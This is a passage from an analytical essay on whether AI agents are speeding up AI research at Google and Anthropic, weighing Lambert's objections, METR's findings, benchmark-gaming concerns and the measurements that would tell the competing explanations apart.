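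Lambert also makes more specific objections, based on experience of training models. He accepts that agents can already lower a single error score, but says a lower score doesn't always produce a model that people find more useful. In his view, more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He adds that the best researchers make many ideas work together. Consistent with this concern, agents tend to run out of improvements on a single score, as they did in METR's speedrun test.

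A reader of the essay replied that better models will produce better synthetic data, and that this "data flywheel" makes complexity less of a problem. The reader expected AI to be the best mathematician by 2027 and to succeed at programming soon after, because proofs and programs have closely related structures. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems later in 2026 support the prediction about mathematics. But the reply applies less well to Lambert's example of post-training, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a general-purpose model has improved in the right balance of ways.

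Lambert thinks one researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Similar agents also tend to try similar solutions. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is also sceptical that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains.

Davidson and Houlden's model allows for this kind of loss, which makes acceleration more gradual but doesn't change the threshold. With their exponent of about 0.3, ten times as many agents double the pace of research and 100 times as many quadruple it. Lambert's objection rules out acceleration only if the gain from extra agents reaches a ceiling, which he thinks it will. OpenAI's figures for August don't show whether it does, because its agents worked only about three days for each day of human work, which is still in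 the range where Lambert expects large gains.

The remaining friction is institutional, because managers decide who gets computing power. Lambert considers this friction fairly minor, though he doubts that companies will give AI control of research compute worth billions of dollars. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models. The size of that part matters, since an agent that can start small tests has far less control than one that can commit a full training run.

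Progress can still accelerate when some of the benefit from improvements is lost. In Burtsev's model, with a recursive gain of 3 and a hardness of 1, improvements keep building on themselves unless more than two-thirds of the benefit is lost. Lambert argues that losses grow as companies add agents and compute, but the essay gives no measurements of how quickly.

The prediction of linear progress also needs a scale, since the same progress could look linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential in time horizons. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step because automating engineering would permanently raise the rate of experiments, so a faster year is compatible with his view. His view would be hard to defend if the pace kept rising for several generations on a scale he had accepted in advance.

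### Why Google and Anthropic might have different results

The two companies' results may be closer than "no significant acceleration" and "twice as fast" suggest. METR thought a speed-up of only 1.3 times at Anthropic would not be surprising. Google may not have counted a small speed-up as significant, so true speed-ups of 1.2 times at Google and 1.4 times at Anthropic could fit both reports. The companies also use different indices, and Google's word "steady" may describe a different period from METR's comparison, which starts in March 2024.

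They also appear to treat unusually good models differently. Google attributed Argon's extra points to compute and kept its finding of a steady trend. METR fitted a steeper line to Anthropic's scores from October 2025 onwards, including Claude Mythos's high score. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards. The scores fit this fairly well with a slope 1.63 times the one before Mythos, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9. The two figures use different starting dates, but they suggest that a single jump could account for some of the measured acceleration, though not easily all of it.

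Argon could be a one-time jump or the start of a steeper trend, and a single model isn't enough to tell which. Google might have to revise its conclusion if the models after Argon improve faster.

After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each show one acceleration on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer asks whether both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

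This explanation is a serious alternative to the view that coding agents caused the speed-up. METR's baseline covers the period when reasoning models arrived in the industry, but that doesn't rule the explanation out if Anthropic had not yet gained much from them. METR did examine Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't weigh that evidence because of the redactions. The same explanation could account for Google's report of no speed-up if Google's own shift came before the period the report covers.

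Anthropic may also get more from its AI. The share of code written by AI doesn't explain this, because 虎嗅网 puts it at 80% to 90% for Anthropic and OpenAI, slightly below Google's. Differences in the models, the tools around them or the supply of chips could matter more. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* attributed Google DeepMind's weak position to departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. If so, some of the benefit from better AI may have gone into making up for lost staff, and the later reorganisation could have produced Argon's jump. But SemiAnalysis also put Google's chance of regaining the lead at zero, two months before Argon beat Google's own trend, so its diagnosis deserves some caution.

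Both companies have reasons to emphasise self-improvement in some settings and play it down in others. Google's investors are paying for a lot of computing power, which gives the company a reason to emphasise self-improvement in an interview. In *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, Efrati reports that the laboratory's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". In a safety report, the same claim would raise awkward questions about whether Google's precautions were strong enough. Anthropic had similar reasons for caution in its risk reports, but also a reason to sound optimistic before a share sale that, Salvaggio reports, aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The most important difference is that METR examined Anthropic's data, while Google's finding comes only from Google.

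### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that the companies, or an outside evaluator with access to their data, could check.

| Possible reason for the difference | What the data should then show |
|---|---|
| Different indices or baselines | On one index and over the same dates, both companies speed up by similar amounts |
| Argon's extra compute | Google's later models improve at the old rate, from a higher level |
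| Later adoption of reinforcement learning at Anthropic | Anthropic's spending on it rises sharply just before its models speed up, and its progress then stays at the new rate |
| More useful AI at Anthropic | Given the same task and number of chips, its staff gain more from their newest model than Google's staff do from theirs |
| Selective reporting | Outside evaluators who see Google's internal data reach a different conclusion |

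A common index would be the easiest place to start, but it should use tasks the companies have not trained for. Lambert warned in an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals. Leading models score up to 5% on a difficult new test when it appears, and new models, which may have trained on data in the test's format, soon score above 20%. A company that began to focus on benchmarks in late 2025 would seem to accelerate on an index built from them, even if its research had not sped up.

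The companies would also have to separate better algorithms from larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks them to publish their own measurements of algorithmic progress. Because some methods work best at large scale, a company that keeps comparing its models with an old design can record algorithmic progress just by using more compute. Comparing each new method with the one used a few months earlier, at the same scale, removes most of this effect. Davidson guesses that companies already measure progress this way.

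With such measurements from both companies, and the dates when their researchers got each new model, an evaluator could test whether algorithms improved faster after the researchers got better AI. Google's steady index would be much stronger evidence against feedback if its algorithmic progress had also stayed steady while its researchers' tools improved. But the index could also have stayed steady because faster algorithmic progress offset slower growth in training compute.
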